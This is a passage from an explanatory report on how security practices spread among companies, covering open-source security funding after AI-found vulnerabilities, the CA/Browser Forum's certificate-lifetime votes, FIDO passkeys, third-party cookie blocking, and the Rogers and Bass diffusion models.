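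In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These seven funders represent five companies, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google DeepMind is part of Google. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, supported the effort but warned that grants alone would not solve the problem.

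The next month Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and the rest to the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts Log4j. AWS had given $2.5 million in March, exactly a fifth of the total from five companies. If all five, including Anthropic, gave equal shares, Anthropic also gave $2.5 million in March and may have announced the same donation twice.

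In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a further $35 million fund. The fund also consists of credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits probably cost Anthropic less than their face value, and they cannot pay a maintainer's salary.

Salaries matter because people are increasingly the scarce resource. Anthropic reports in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its models found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them. In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* that many projects still lack reliable funding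 for maintenance.

Several programmes provide people to help maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a scheme in which security engineers check what its models find and help maintainers write fixes. Trail of Bits, the security firm that runs the scheme with OpenAI, reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the engineers proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects in the first week. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) explains that GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Alpha-Omega had already paid for security experts to work inside open-source communities, and in May it started a dedicated programme for this. Its *SEIRs* lists PHP and the Linux kernel among the communities covered.

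The largest joint effort is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation and about twenty companies and other organisations launched in June. The Linux Foundation (2026) describes a shared team that will receive reports, remove duplicates and work with maintainers on fixes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that every member must lend between one and ten engineers and pay a fee, which determines the benefits it receives. Reserving these benefits for members eases the free-rider problem, while the fixes still go to everyone.

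Akrites also promises to maintain important software that has no active maintainer. This is closer to lasting upkeep than a single grant, but it would not have covered XZ, whose maintainer was overstretched but still active.

Akrites' founders warn in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that every extra party who knows about an unfixed flaw makes a leak more likely. This also applies to Akrites' own members, one of which, Chainguard, released its PHP fix before everyone else in October.

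Chainguard also leads Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies with a similar purpose. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) reports that by late June Athena had processed over 20,000 findings and written more than 2,000 fixes. Poireault counts five such efforts announced within about two months. All five aim to spare maintainers confusion, but maintainers may now have to deal with several coalitions.

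### Who keeps paying

| Crisis | Pledged | Known to have been paid or delivered | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | $5.4 million by the end of May | Support for at least three projects; total unclear | Fund merged into OpenSSF in 2020 |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | $30 million of an estimated $150 million | Total unclear; Alpha-Omega, a separate fund, had granted over $20 million by March 2026 | Plan costed for two years; OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega still active |
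| XZ, 2024 | No comparable shared fund | | |
| CVE, 2025 | No comparable company fund | Government contract extended | 11 months |
| AI-found flaws, 2026 | $12.5 million in grants; $4 million in donations, perhaps partly the same money; up to $135 million in credits | Total unclear; engineers already at work on some projects | Under a year so far |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft backed the 2014 fund, the 2022 plan, the March 2026 grants and Akrites. Facebook, now Meta, backed the 2014 fund but is not listed as a backer of the other three. A small group with a lot at stake may therefore keep paying while others join and leave. In the example, a company that valued the fix at more than 10 would pay for it alone.

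AI companies have their own reasons to join that group. If criminals used Claude to break into hospitals through a flaw in a free software library, Anthropic would get much of the blame, and governments might restrict its models. Free credits may also win the companies customers. These incentives could outlast the publicity around a single crisis, though they favour work that uses the companies' own models.

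Companies commit far more when they can reserve the benefits for their customers. According to Poireault, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat committed $5 billion to Lightwell, which fixes open-source software for Red Hat's business customers. That is 400 times the March grants, though the figure may cover much besides security fixes.

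## How do industry bodies get rivals to follow one rule?

Repairs paid for by a shared fund also benefit companies that gave nothing to it. But some security problems persist until nearly every company changes how it works, however much money anyone gives. Rivals have formed industry bodies to agree on such changes. The CA/Browser Forum sets rules for the certificates behind HTTPS, and the FIDO Alliance designs a way to log in without a password.

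Certificate authorities follow the CA/Browser Forum's rules because browser makers can reject their certificates if they don't. Nobody can punish a website for ignoring the FIDO Alliance's login method, so the method has had to spread by being easy to use and working on almost every device.

| | CA/Browser Forum | FIDO Alliance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | First meeting in May 2005 | Public launch in February 2013 |
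| Founders | Certificate authorities and browser makers | Six companies, including PayPal and Lenovo |
| Members | Certificate authorities, and makers of browsers and other software that checks certificates | Device makers, banks, online services and security firms |
| Who approves a rule | Two-thirds of the authorities voting and a majority of the browser makers voting | The board |
| Cost of ignoring it | Browsers may stop accepting the authority's certificates | No certification mark for the product |

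### Why one careless authority endangers every website

By default, a browser accepts a certificate for any website from any certificate authority on its trusted list. Google may get its certificates from a careful authority, but the browser will also accept a certificate for google.com from a careless one that Google has never dealt with. In October 2024, Chrome trusted over 2,300 authority certificates, according to *Moving Forward, Together* by the Chrome Root Program, the Google team that manages the list. Only about half of them issued certificates for websites.

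In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and took control of all eight of its certificate servers. SecurityWeek reports that investigators found 531 false certificates, including some for Google, Microsoft and the British intelligence service MI6. The intruder had altered the log files, so there may have been more.

Someone then used false certificates to eavesdrop on people in Iran for about two months, according to *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'* by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The eavesdropper could pose as Google, read what a user sent and pass it on to the real site without the browser showing a warning. The investigators estimated that this exposed about 300,000 Iranians. Gmail had used HTTPS by default for more than a year, but that didn't protect these users because their browsers had set up the encrypted connection with the eavesdropper.

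De Tomas Colatin's *DigiNotar (2011)* records that browser makers blacklisted all of DigiNotar's certificates and that the company went bankrupt. Certificate authorities remain vulnerable. Google has since announced that a researcher reported the compromise of private keys belonging to eight intermediate authorities run by another company, eMudhra.

### Public logs of certificates

Outsiders had no list of the certificates DigiNotar had issued, so Google could not look for false ones in its own name. After the breach, Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. It works like this:

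1. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits it to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate to a list that nobody can secretly edit.
3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it lacks enough receipts.
5. The owner of the domain watches the logs for certificates it did not order.

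Chrome has required these receipts for all new public certificates since 2018. An intruder who took over a certificate authority would have to record a false Google certificate in a public log before Chrome would accept it. The logs don't stop the authority from issuing the certificate, and they only help if someone checks them. The logs also let outsiders check whether authorities are following the Forum's rules.

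### How the Forum makes a rule

In *It all happened 10 years ago*, Roylance (2015) recalls bringing the founders of the CA/Browser Forum together in New York. The Forum adopted rules for a premium type of certificate in 2007 and minimum standards for all public website certificates in 2011 (CA/Browser Forum, 2013).

A member needs two others to endorse a proposal before it can go to a vote. The members discuss it for at least a week and then have seven days to vote. It passes only with a majority of votes from both the browser makers and the certificate authorities, so neither group can outvote the other.

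The CA/Browser Forum cannot enforce its own rules. Its *Bylaws* say that it has "no regulatory or industry powers", and it has no bank account. Browser makers enforce the rules instead. According to the Forum's *Information for Potential Members*, a browser maker can join the working group on website certificates only if it publicly requires certificate authorities to follow the Forum's standards. To join, a certificate authority must pass an independent audit and issue certificates that at least one member on the browser side accepts.

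### The fight over certificate lifetimes

A certificate confirms who controlled a domain on the day the authority checked. If the bakery sells its domain a month after getting a two-year certificate, it could still use that certificate to impersonate the new owner for the next 23 months. Long lifetimes also delay security fixes. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) notes that phasing out one weak type of signature took five years because certificates could last that long.

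An authority can cancel a certificate early, but browsers don't always find out. Browser makers therefore wanted certificates to expire sooner, which meant owners would have to replace them more often.

In February 2017, the CA/Browser Forum voted on a proposal to cut the maximum lifetime of website certificates from about three years to about one. Only one certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, voted for it, and 24 voted against, according to Helme, a security researcher. The Forum settled on 825 days instead. Google tried again to shorten the limit in 2019.

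| Vote | Proposed limit | Authorities for and against | Browser side for and against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2019 | About one year | 11–20 | 7–0 | Failed |
| July 2020 | 398 days, with other browser rules | 15–4 | 5–0 | Passed |
| April 2025 | 47 days, in stages | 25–0 | 4–0 | Passed |

In *Ballot SC22*, Bailey (2019) argued on behalf of the authority Entrust, then called Entrust Datacard, that nobody had produced a thorough analysis showing that the benefits of the change outweighed the burden. Three authorities had also surveyed their customers, and 82% of the 3,850 organisations that replied opposed the change. Customers with strong objections were probably more likely to answer, but 75% of the Entrust customers who replied had no automation for replacing certificates, so a shorter limit would mean more work by hand.

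Apple then acted alone, announcing at the Forum's meeting in February 2020 that Safari would reject certificates issued on or after 1 September that were valid for more than 398 days (Entrust, 2020). An authority could still sell a two-year certificate, but the buyer's website would not work properly on an iPhone.

The Forum voted on the same limit that July, as part of a package of rules that browser makers had already adopted or planned. The result hardly mattered by then, because Mozilla said it intended to pursue the limit through its own policy if the vote failed, and every authority Mozilla had surveyed already planned to comply by September.

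The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) and *Ballot SC031* (2020) list how each member voted. Seven of the 15 certificate authorities that voted yes in 2020 had voted no ten months earlier. If they had voted no again, the proposal would have failed by 8 votes to 11. The arguments for shorter certificate lifetimes had barely changed in those months, so Apple's decision is the most likely reason they switched.

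Cisco, which votes on the browser side, supported the 398-day limit but abstained. Purvis (2020), in *VOTING BEGINS*, explained that the company worried about the precedent of reviving measures the Forum had rejected and its effect on future cooperation.

### From 398 days to 47

The 2025 vote went much more smoothly. An Apple employee made the proposal, and Google, Mozilla and the authority Sectigo endorsed it. No authority voted against it, although five abstained. At least six authorities that had opposed a one-year limit in 2019 now voted for a limit of less than seven weeks, as the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) shows.

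The limit on certificate lifetimes fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. By then, a certificate authority may reuse a check of who controls a domain for only ten days, down from 398.

A 47-day limit means replacing each certificate about eight times a year, which is tedious by hand but easy with software like Let's Encrypt's. The long timetable also gave other customers time to automate. These are good reasons for authorities to have changed their minds, but the authorities had also learned in 2020 that voting no might not stop the change. The vote alone can't show which mattered more.

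Apple's proposal was also stricter than the 90-day limit Google had been considering. The browser makers do not always start with the same plan, so the certificate authorities may have some room to bargain with them.

### What happens to an authority that breaks the rules

Browsers do not always remove a certificate authority that breaks a rule. GoDaddy voted for the 398-day limit in July 2020 and then issued certificates that exceeded it. Sleevi filed a public report, *GoDaddy*, that linked to one of them, so anyone could confirm the violation by comparing the certificate's start and end dates. GoDaddy dealt with the problem, and Mozilla's staff closed the case.

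Symantec lost its place after a much longer dispute. It had about 30% of the certificate market, according to *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017), a post on the law blog Terms.Law. Google alleged that Symantec had improperly issued 30,000 certificates, while Symantec insisted that only 127 were suspicious.

*Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out a gradual removal of trust in Symantec's certificates. Chrome rejected the older certificates in spring 2018 and the rest that October. Google (2018) let businesses postpone the change on their own computers until January 2019. Symantec agreed to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, a rival, for $950 million and a stake of about 30%.

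Symantec's size probably gave its customers more time, since an immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web, but the company still lost its status as a trusted certificate authority. DigiNotar, which was much smaller and had lost control of its servers, got no such transition period.

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust that November, citing years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla made a similar decision, and Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo in 2025.

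Entrust had been a leading opponent of shorter lifetimes, but its loss of Chrome's trust does not appear to have been revenge. GlobalSign and GoDaddy also voted no in 2019, and both were still in business as trusted authorities in 2025. Entrust lost customers because Chrome stopped trusting it, but it was still a voting member of the Forum in April 2025, when it was one of the five that abstained.

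### Does the Forum decide or ratify?

On disputed questions, the Forum mostly ratifies what browser makers are prepared to impose. Its votes can delay them, and browser makers accepted longer-lasting certificates for three years after the 2017 proposal failed. Apple ended that delay without winning a vote. It didn't need other browser makers to join it, because few websites will buy a certificate that fails for all Safari users.

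Chrome's plan to stop trusting authorities' P-256 keys in March 2027 bypasses even that stage. Google announced it on 3 December 2026, giving websites 102 days to replace affected certificates. Google says it has contacted the authorities concerned, but its announcement mentions no Forum vote. By contrast, the 47-day limit will take almost four years to come into force. The threat from quantum computers may justify the short notice, but the authorities have little say in that judgement.

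Certificate authorities have more influence over the details. Chrome's team first proposed to drop each authority's main certificate after seven years, then extended this to 15 after hearing from the authorities. The Chrome Root Program's slides, *CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025), mention 98 comments from 19 authorities on a later draft policy. Those comments led to changes and a second round of comments. This influence would not appear in a count of Forum votes.

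The Forum is also useful when its members agree. The 2026 version of the Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* describes a rule that authorities must check who controls a domain from several places on the internet, so that an attacker who misdirects traffic in one place can't fool them. Everyone who voted supported it. Without a shared rule, an authority would have to work out the strictest combination of the browser makers' demands, and auditors might not check every demand.

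### A login method that nobody has to adopt

The FIDO Alliance deals with a different weakness, which is that people can give their passwords to the wrong site. An early remedy was two-factor login, which New America describes as asking for something the user knows and something the user has. Google offered it to all its users in February 2011. After entering a password, they typed a short code from their phone.

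In January 2018 a Google engineer told a conference that fewer than 10% of active Google accounts used two-factor login. This fits Gupta's conclusion that security measures spread most easily when they cause customers little or no inconvenience. Two-factor login adds a step for the user, while HTTPS works without any effort from the person browsing.

Criminals can also steal the codes. Suppose Ana follows a link in a fake email to a copy of her bank's website. She types in her password and code, and the criminals enter both on the real site before the code expires.

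The FIDO Alliance set out to design a login that was both easier and safer. Google joined in April 2013 and Microsoft that December, but Apple did not join until February 2020. Sites had a weak reason to offer a login that might not work on every customer's phone, so they needed all three. In May 2022 the three companies jointly promised to support passkeys, which replace the password altogether. Here is how Ana would use one:

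1. When she sets up the passkey, her phone makes a public and a private key for the bank's web address, much as an encrypted messaging app does, and gives the bank only the public one.
2. When she logs in, the bank's site sends a random number.
3. Her browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address of the site she is actually visiting.
4. Ana unlocks the passkey with her fingerprint or the phone's PIN.
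5. The phone uses the private key to sign a reply that contains the random number and the site's address.
6. The bank checks the reply with the public key.

On the fake site, the login stops at step 3. The address is wrong, so the browser won't offer the bank's passkey, even if Ana believes the site is real. She has no password or code to type in. The random number changes each time, so criminals can't reuse an old reply.

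This protection depends on the browser correctly identifying the site it has reached, which it does using certificates. A criminal who controlled Ana's connection and had a false certificate for the bank's real address could still get between her and the bank. Passkeys therefore rely partly on the CA/Browser Forum's rules for certificates.

### What the results show

Google tested the idea on its own staff before passkeys existed. In early 2017 it began requiring all employees to log in with security keys, small physical devices that check a site's address in the same way. In July 2018 Google told the journalist Brian Krebs that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since then. This is Google's own claim, and it has no comparison group. Google could also require its staff to use the keys and could replace any they lost, which is harder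 for a bank to do with its customers.

Google says people were using passkeys on more than 800 million of its accounts by October 2024. Much of this growth came from convenience, since using a fingerprint is quicker than typing a password and a code. But most of those accounts also kept a password. If Ana's bank still accepts her password, the fake site can ask for that instead.

Account recovery raises a similar problem. Someone who loses a phone needs another way into their bank account. If the bank resets access after an email or a text message, a criminal may be able to get in the same way. Apple, Google and other companies reduce the need for resets by copying passkeys to a customer's other devices, but the customer then depends on their account with that company.

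Passkeys have led to complaints about lock-in. Someone with a hundred passkeys in Apple's password manager may hesitate to switch to another company's if they have to create each one again. In October 2024, the FIDO Alliance published a draft standard for moving passkeys between password managers, but it helps only if both managers support it. Apple added support for transfers in 2025.

Passkeys differ most clearly from certificates when a company does nothing. A certificate authority that ignores the 47-day limit will issue certificates that browsers reject, and anyone can see the violation in the public logs. A shop that ignores passkeys keeps its customers, who log in with passwords as before. The FIDO Alliance can test whether a product follows its standard, but it can't make the shop adopt passkeys.

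Browser makers could in theory discourage passwords as they discouraged plain HTTP, by warning people before they type a password. That would be harsh while many customers have no passkey and some have no device that supports one.

### What rivals may not agree on

US and EU competition law limits this kind of cooperation by banning agreements between companies that unduly restrict competition. Technical standards are usually acceptable because they let products work together, but companies can use a standard to shut out a rival. In the 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic pipes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the leading steel company was not immune from an antitrust claim.

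The CA/Browser Forum opens its in-person meetings with an antitrust warning. Members must not discuss prices, costs, profit margins, planned services or customers, or divide up the market among themselves. They must not use the Forum to hold back another member's products. AI developers face similar limits when they cooperate through their own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

An agreement among rivals to exclude a particular company carries especially high legal risk. If the browser makers had voted together to ban Entrust, Entrust could have accused them of an illegal boycott. Each browser maker instead decides under its own published policy, which makes that accusation harder to prove. A very large company still faces legal risk when it acts alone. France and Italy, for example, both fined Apple over its tracking prompt.

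## Does a firm's business model predict whether it holds out?

Companies usually resist practices that would cut into their main source of income, as Google has with limits on web tracking. But many have also held out against practices that would have cost them little, so business models explain only some of the holdouts.

This section tests the hypothesis that a company adopts a practice late, weakly or not at all when the practice reduces its main source of income. The hypothesis would be wrong if companies often adopted such practices early and turned them on for everyone. It would be less useful if companies that earn money in the same way behaved very differently, or if most holdouts had no income to lose from adopting.

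The hypothesis is impossible to disprove if the only evidence that a practice would cost a company money is that the company resisted it. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires separate evidence of the expected loss, which exists for third-party cookies.

### Who blocked third-party cookies

A third-party cookie comes from a company other than the site a person is visiting, such as an advertising network. If Ana reads a recipe and then a news story, and both pages carry adverts from the same network, her browser sends that network the same cookie both times, so the network can tell that one person read both pages.

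| Date | Browser | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2013 | Firefox | Mozilla postponed a plan to block these cookies by default |
| 2017 | Safari | Apple introduced its first version of Intelligent Tracking Prevention |
| 2019 | Firefox | Mozilla blocked known trackers by default |
| Early 2020 | Chrome | Google planned to remove third-party cookies within two years |
| March 2020 | Safari | Apple blocked all third-party cookies by default |
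| 2022 | Firefox | Mozilla confined each cookie to the site where it was created |
| 2022 | Chrome | Google postponed removal to late 2024 |
| July 2024 | Chrome | Google dropped the removal and planned to ask users instead |
| April 2025 | Chrome | Google dropped that plan too |

The Safari dates come from WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*, and the later Firefox dates come from Mozilla's *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide*. Fortune (2024) describes Google's repeated delays.

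Apple earns most of its money from devices, so blocking third-party cookies cost it little. Mozilla didn't depend on tracking either, yet it hesitated for years. Threatpost's *Mozilla Refining Third Party Cookie Patch in Firefox* reports that the company wanted more testing in 2013. The advertising trade body IAB recalls an "uproar" from advertisers and retailers, but also reports that Mozilla attributed the delay to mistakes in the patch, which, for example, blocked cookies from a site's other domains and allowed cookies from sites people had opened by accident.

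### What Google stood to lose

In the first half of 2024, Google and other advertising companies tested what would happen without third-party cookies, using a method developed with Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). They compared small, randomly chosen groups of Chrome browsers. One group kept the cookies. Another had only the Privacy Sandbox, Google's set of replacement tools, and a third had neither.

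The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) found that publishers earned about 30% less from each advert without third-party cookies, even with Google's tools. In a separate test, Google estimated its own loss at 0–10% for search adverts and 10–20% for YouTube. The losses might have shrunk as more companies adopted the new tools, which few were using yet.

Search adverts are Google's largest business, so most of its income was fairly safe. Removing the cookies might even have helped Google against its competitors. They would have lost their main way of recognising people across websites, while Google would still have known what people did on its own services. This concern led the CMA to accept binding commitments from Google in February 2022 (CMA, 2025). Google had to consult other companies, involve the regulator in the design and avoid favouring its own advertising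 business.

Google's retreat is therefore weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it first appears. Chavez (2025), in *Next steps for Privacy Sandbox and tracking protections in Chrome*, attributed the April decision partly to disagreement among publishers, developers, regulators and advertisers. The decision also came five days after a US court ruled that Google was a monopoly in advertising technology, according to PPC Land's *Chrome kills most Privacy Sandbox technologies after adoption fails*. That October, Google retired most of the replacement tools, citing low adoption (Chavez, 2025, *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*), but advertisers had little reason to adopt them once Google had decided to keep the cookies.

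Google's behaviour before the CMA got involved is better evidence. Apple and Mozilla had both restricted tracking by default by 2019, while Google had only begun to plan for it by early 2020. Google said on the Chromium Blog that it would remove third-party cookies only once replacements met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers, whereas Apple had not waited for advertisers to have a replacement.

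### Two signals, one with a law behind it

Do Not Track was a milder measure than blocking cookies. A user could turn on a setting that added "DNT: 1" to every request the browser sent, asking sites not to track them. According to LWN, Firefox, Internet Explorer and Safari added it in early 2011, and Chrome followed in November 2012.

Sites could ignore the Do Not Track signal, and nearly all did. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), the final version of the specification, set no rules for what a site had to do on receiving the signal. It also barred ordinary browsers from turning the signal on by default, because the signal was meant to express a deliberate choice.

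Advertisers had an obvious financial reason to ignore Do Not Track, but people also disagreed about what it meant. University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) notes that it was unclear whether a site had to stop all data collection or could still count its visitors. The Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry group, left the World Wide Web Consortium's talks on a standard after more than two years, saying they could no longer produce a workable one (AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits Do Not Track Group*). The NAI, another trade group, argued in *It Is Time to Move On* that the few remaining participants had competitive interests in the outcome. The consortium closed the working group in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its specification.

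Global Privacy Control (GPC) sends a similar but narrower signal, asking websites not to sell or share the user's personal data. Zimmeck (2026), in *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control*, compares it to a little robot that presses the opt-out button on each website. The important difference is that about a dozen US states require businesses to honour such signals, according to Privacy Daily's *Browser Engines Carved Out From California Opt-Out Preference Bill* (2025). W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* also mentions a joint investigation by California, Colorado and Connecticut.

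Google's Chrome browser still offered Do Not Track in July 2026, but in 2025 it had no built-in setting for GPC. When California considered requiring browsers to offer such a signal, Google took no public position but privately emailed small businesses, urging them to sign a petition against the bill, according to The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* (2025). Google had used the same tactic against a similar bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

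Google's behavior seems to strongly support the hypothesis. Advertising income may explain why it accepted a signal that advertisers could ignore but lobbied against a requirement to offer GPC, which they had to obey. It can't explain why Apple didn't build GPC into Safari. Microsoft's Edge didn't have it built in either, and Inside Privacy put the desktop market share of browsers that did at less than 10%.

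A law California passed in 2025 requires every browser to include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, *California's Opt Me Out Act*, 2026). In January 2026, a developer announced work on Global Privacy Control (GPC) for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome (Czarnecki, *Intent to Prototype*, 2026).

### How adverts delayed HTTPS at news sites

Advertising also slowed the adoption of HTTPS, although encryption did not threaten advertising itself. A news page often contains material from several advertising and audience-measurement companies. A newspaper that switched to HTTPS before all of them did risked showing its readers security warnings or losing adverts that paid for its journalism.

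In March 2015 the IAB urged advertising companies to support HTTPS and said that 80% of its members' delivery systems already supported it. Norcie and Hall (2015), in *No Half Measures*, doubted that support was that high across the whole industry. They cited research that found support among only 38% of the advertisers listed on an industry opt-out page.

Even at the higher figure, many newspapers would have had at least one supplier that didn't support HTTPS. Suppose a newspaper uses five suppliers, each with an 80% chance of supporting it. If those chances are independent, all five will support it only about a third of the time. If each supplier's chance is 38%, all five will support it less than 1% of the time. A newspaper could replace the suppliers without HTTPS support, but it might earn less from the ones that remained.

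This problem eased as advertising companies added HTTPS. Norcie and Hall warned that companies that delayed could lose customers to rivals that already supported it. By around 2020 Chrome was loading nearly all pages over HTTPS, which would have been very hard if much of the web's advertising had still been unencrypted.

HTTPS also protected advertising income. Center for Democracy & Technology's *The Time Has Come to Move to HTTPS!* (2016) warned publishers that internet providers could remove adverts from unencrypted pages and insert their own. A newspaper therefore had a financial reason to delay HTTPS until its suppliers supported it, and to adopt it after that.

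### Testing the hypothesis more widely

In the table below, "held out" includes companies that adopted a practice late or only in part, as well as those that refused. The predictions depend on whether the practice would noticeably reduce the company's main income.

| Practice | Company | Predicted to hold out? | Held out? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTTPS | Google | No | No; led |
| HTTPS | News sites funded by adverts | Yes, until suppliers switched | Yes, for a time |
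| Transparency reports | Google | No | No; led |
| Transparency reports | Amazon | No | Yes, until 2015 |
| Bug bounties | Apple | No | Yes, until 2016; until 2019 for most researchers |
| Bug bounties | Oracle | No | Yes, in 2015 |
| Default phone encryption | Google | No | Yes, until 2019 on cheaper phones |
| End-to-end encryption | WhatsApp | No | No |
| End-to-end encryption | Messenger and Instagram | Unclear | Messenger until 2023; Instagram dropped it in 2026 |
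| Blocking third-party cookies | Apple | No | No; led |
| Blocking third-party cookies | Google | Yes | Yes |
| App tracking prompt | Google | Yes | Yes |
| GPC | Google | Yes | Yes, as of 2025 |
| GPC | Apple | No | Yes, as of 2025 |
| Telling users about government demands | Large US phone companies | No | Yes, as of 2017 |

Leaving aside Messenger and Instagram, all four cases predicted to hold out did so, but so did six of the ten with little income at stake. The four correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because three involve Google and advertising data, and because anyone making these predictions now already knows the results.

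Google adopted HTTPS and transparency reports early, which shows that an advertising company will accept some privacy measures. But neither practice reduced what Google itself knew about its users.

Meta is the hardest company to classify. Its reliance on advertising could give it a reason to keep messages readable, yet its WhatsApp service adopted encryption. WhatsApp sold no adverts at the time, so it arguably had little to lose. But advertising pays for both Messenger and Instagram, so this doesn't explain why Meta later encrypted Messenger and removed encryption from Instagram.

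### Other reasons for holding out

Government pressure can override a company's commercial interests. Apple markets itself on privacy, yet it withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from Britain after a secret order. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, also made it harder for Google to block third-party cookies in Chrome. The CMA intervened because Google both made the browser and sold advertising, so its business model mattered even if lost income was not the main obstacle.

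Old design choices, often called technical debt, explain some delays better than a firm's business model does. Messenger had stored conversations on Meta's servers for years, and many cheap Android phones were too slow for the encryption methods then available. But technical debt can't explain why a company opposes a feature that others have already built, as Google did with GPC.

The large phone companies had little advertising income to protect when they received their poor scorecard ratings. Their customers' lack of alternatives explains those ratings better than advertising does.

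Government contracts might also make a company reluctant to publicise official demands for data. This could help explain why Amazon, which sells cloud computing to US agencies, was late to publish a transparency report. But Microsoft also has large government contracts, and it published its first figures two years before Amazon.

Company culture may explain why Apple and Oracle were slow to welcome outside security researchers. This is hard to test, because outsiders often judge a company's culture from the same behaviour they are trying to explain. Twitter, now X, offers a better test because it relied on advertising before and after Elon Musk bought it, but stopped publishing regular transparency reports under his ownership. The change of owner explains this better than the business model does.

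Even allowing for these explanations, a threat to a company's main income is a useful warning that it will resist a practice. But a company won't necessarily adopt a practice early just because its income is safe. Apple, for example, was late to offer a bug bounty, though doing so didn't threaten its main income.

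## Which theories of diffusion fit the record?

A company's business model can help explain why it resists a practice, but not why a practice that most companies ignored for years suddenly spreads. Researchers have proposed several general explanations of diffusion, the spread of a practice over time. The record of these security practices best supports explanations based on cost and on pressure from powerful companies. Imitation probably mattered too, but it is hard to distinguish from companies reacting separately to the same event.

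### What makes a practice easy to adopt

Everett Rogers, a communication researcher, drew on studies of innovations as different as hybrid corn in Iowa and boiled drinking water in Peru. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (Rogers, 1983), a book first published in 1962, he relates the speed of adoption to five attributes. The Open University defines them roughly like this:

- Relative advantage: how much better the innovation seems than what it replaces.
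- Compatibility: how well it fits the adopter's values, experience and existing technology.
- Complexity: how hard it is to understand and use.
- Trialability: whether people can try it before committing themselves.
- Observability: how easily others can see its benefits.

The scores below take the viewpoint of a company deciding whether to adopt.

| Attribute | HTTPS | Bug bounty | End-to-end encryption |
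| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative advantage | Low for small sites until browsers warned visitors, then high | Low while outsiders reported flaws for free | Mixed: users gain privacy, but the company loses access to messages |
| Compatibility | High, except for sites with unencrypted suppliers | Low at companies used to threatening researchers | High for WhatsApp, low for Messenger |
| Complexity | High until 2015, then low | Medium; lower with a platform | High, even with a free protocol |
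| Trialability | High | High | Medium |
| Observability | High | Low | Low |

A company can try HTTPS on part of its site, or a bug bounty with twenty hackers and one product, and stop if the trial goes badly. It can also offer end-to-end encryption as an option, but a trial with a few willing users reveals little about what will happen to scam warnings or police requests once everyone has it. Browsers show whether a site uses HTTPS, but an encrypted message looks the same as an unencrypted one, and the main benefit of a bounty is preventing break-ins, which is hard to observe.

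HTTPS, which scores best, spread furthest, and end-to-end encryption spread unevenly and has the worst score. This match is weak evidence for the theory because anyone scoring the practices now already knows how they fared. Other people's actions also changed the scores. Let's Encrypt made HTTPS much simpler, and Chrome's warnings gave small sites a reason to want it.

*Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations*, a study of solar panels in Finland, notes that researchers traditionally consider relative advantage the strongest predictor of adoption of the five attributes. Do Not Track fits this view, because browser makers found it easy to add but advertisers gained nothing by obeying it.

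Security practices are also preventive innovations, unlike hybrid corn: people adopt them now to avoid something bad later. Writing about addiction, Rogers (2002) argues in *Diffusion of preventive innovations* that such innovations spread slowly partly because the reward is delayed. This may be why Firesheep had such an effect. Site owners could put off thinking about the danger until Firesheep let anyone demonstrate it in a café.

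### Fitting a curve to HTTPS

In 1969 Frank Bass turned Rogers's account into an equation. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey the many models based on it. In the Bass model, the rate at which the remaining non-adopters adopt is

p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of companies that have adopted by time t. The number p measures influences that don't depend on how many others have adopted, such as advertising or a company's own needs. The number q measures imitation, whose effect grows as more companies adopt. Multiplying the rate by the share still to adopt, 1 − F(t), gives how fast F(t) grows.

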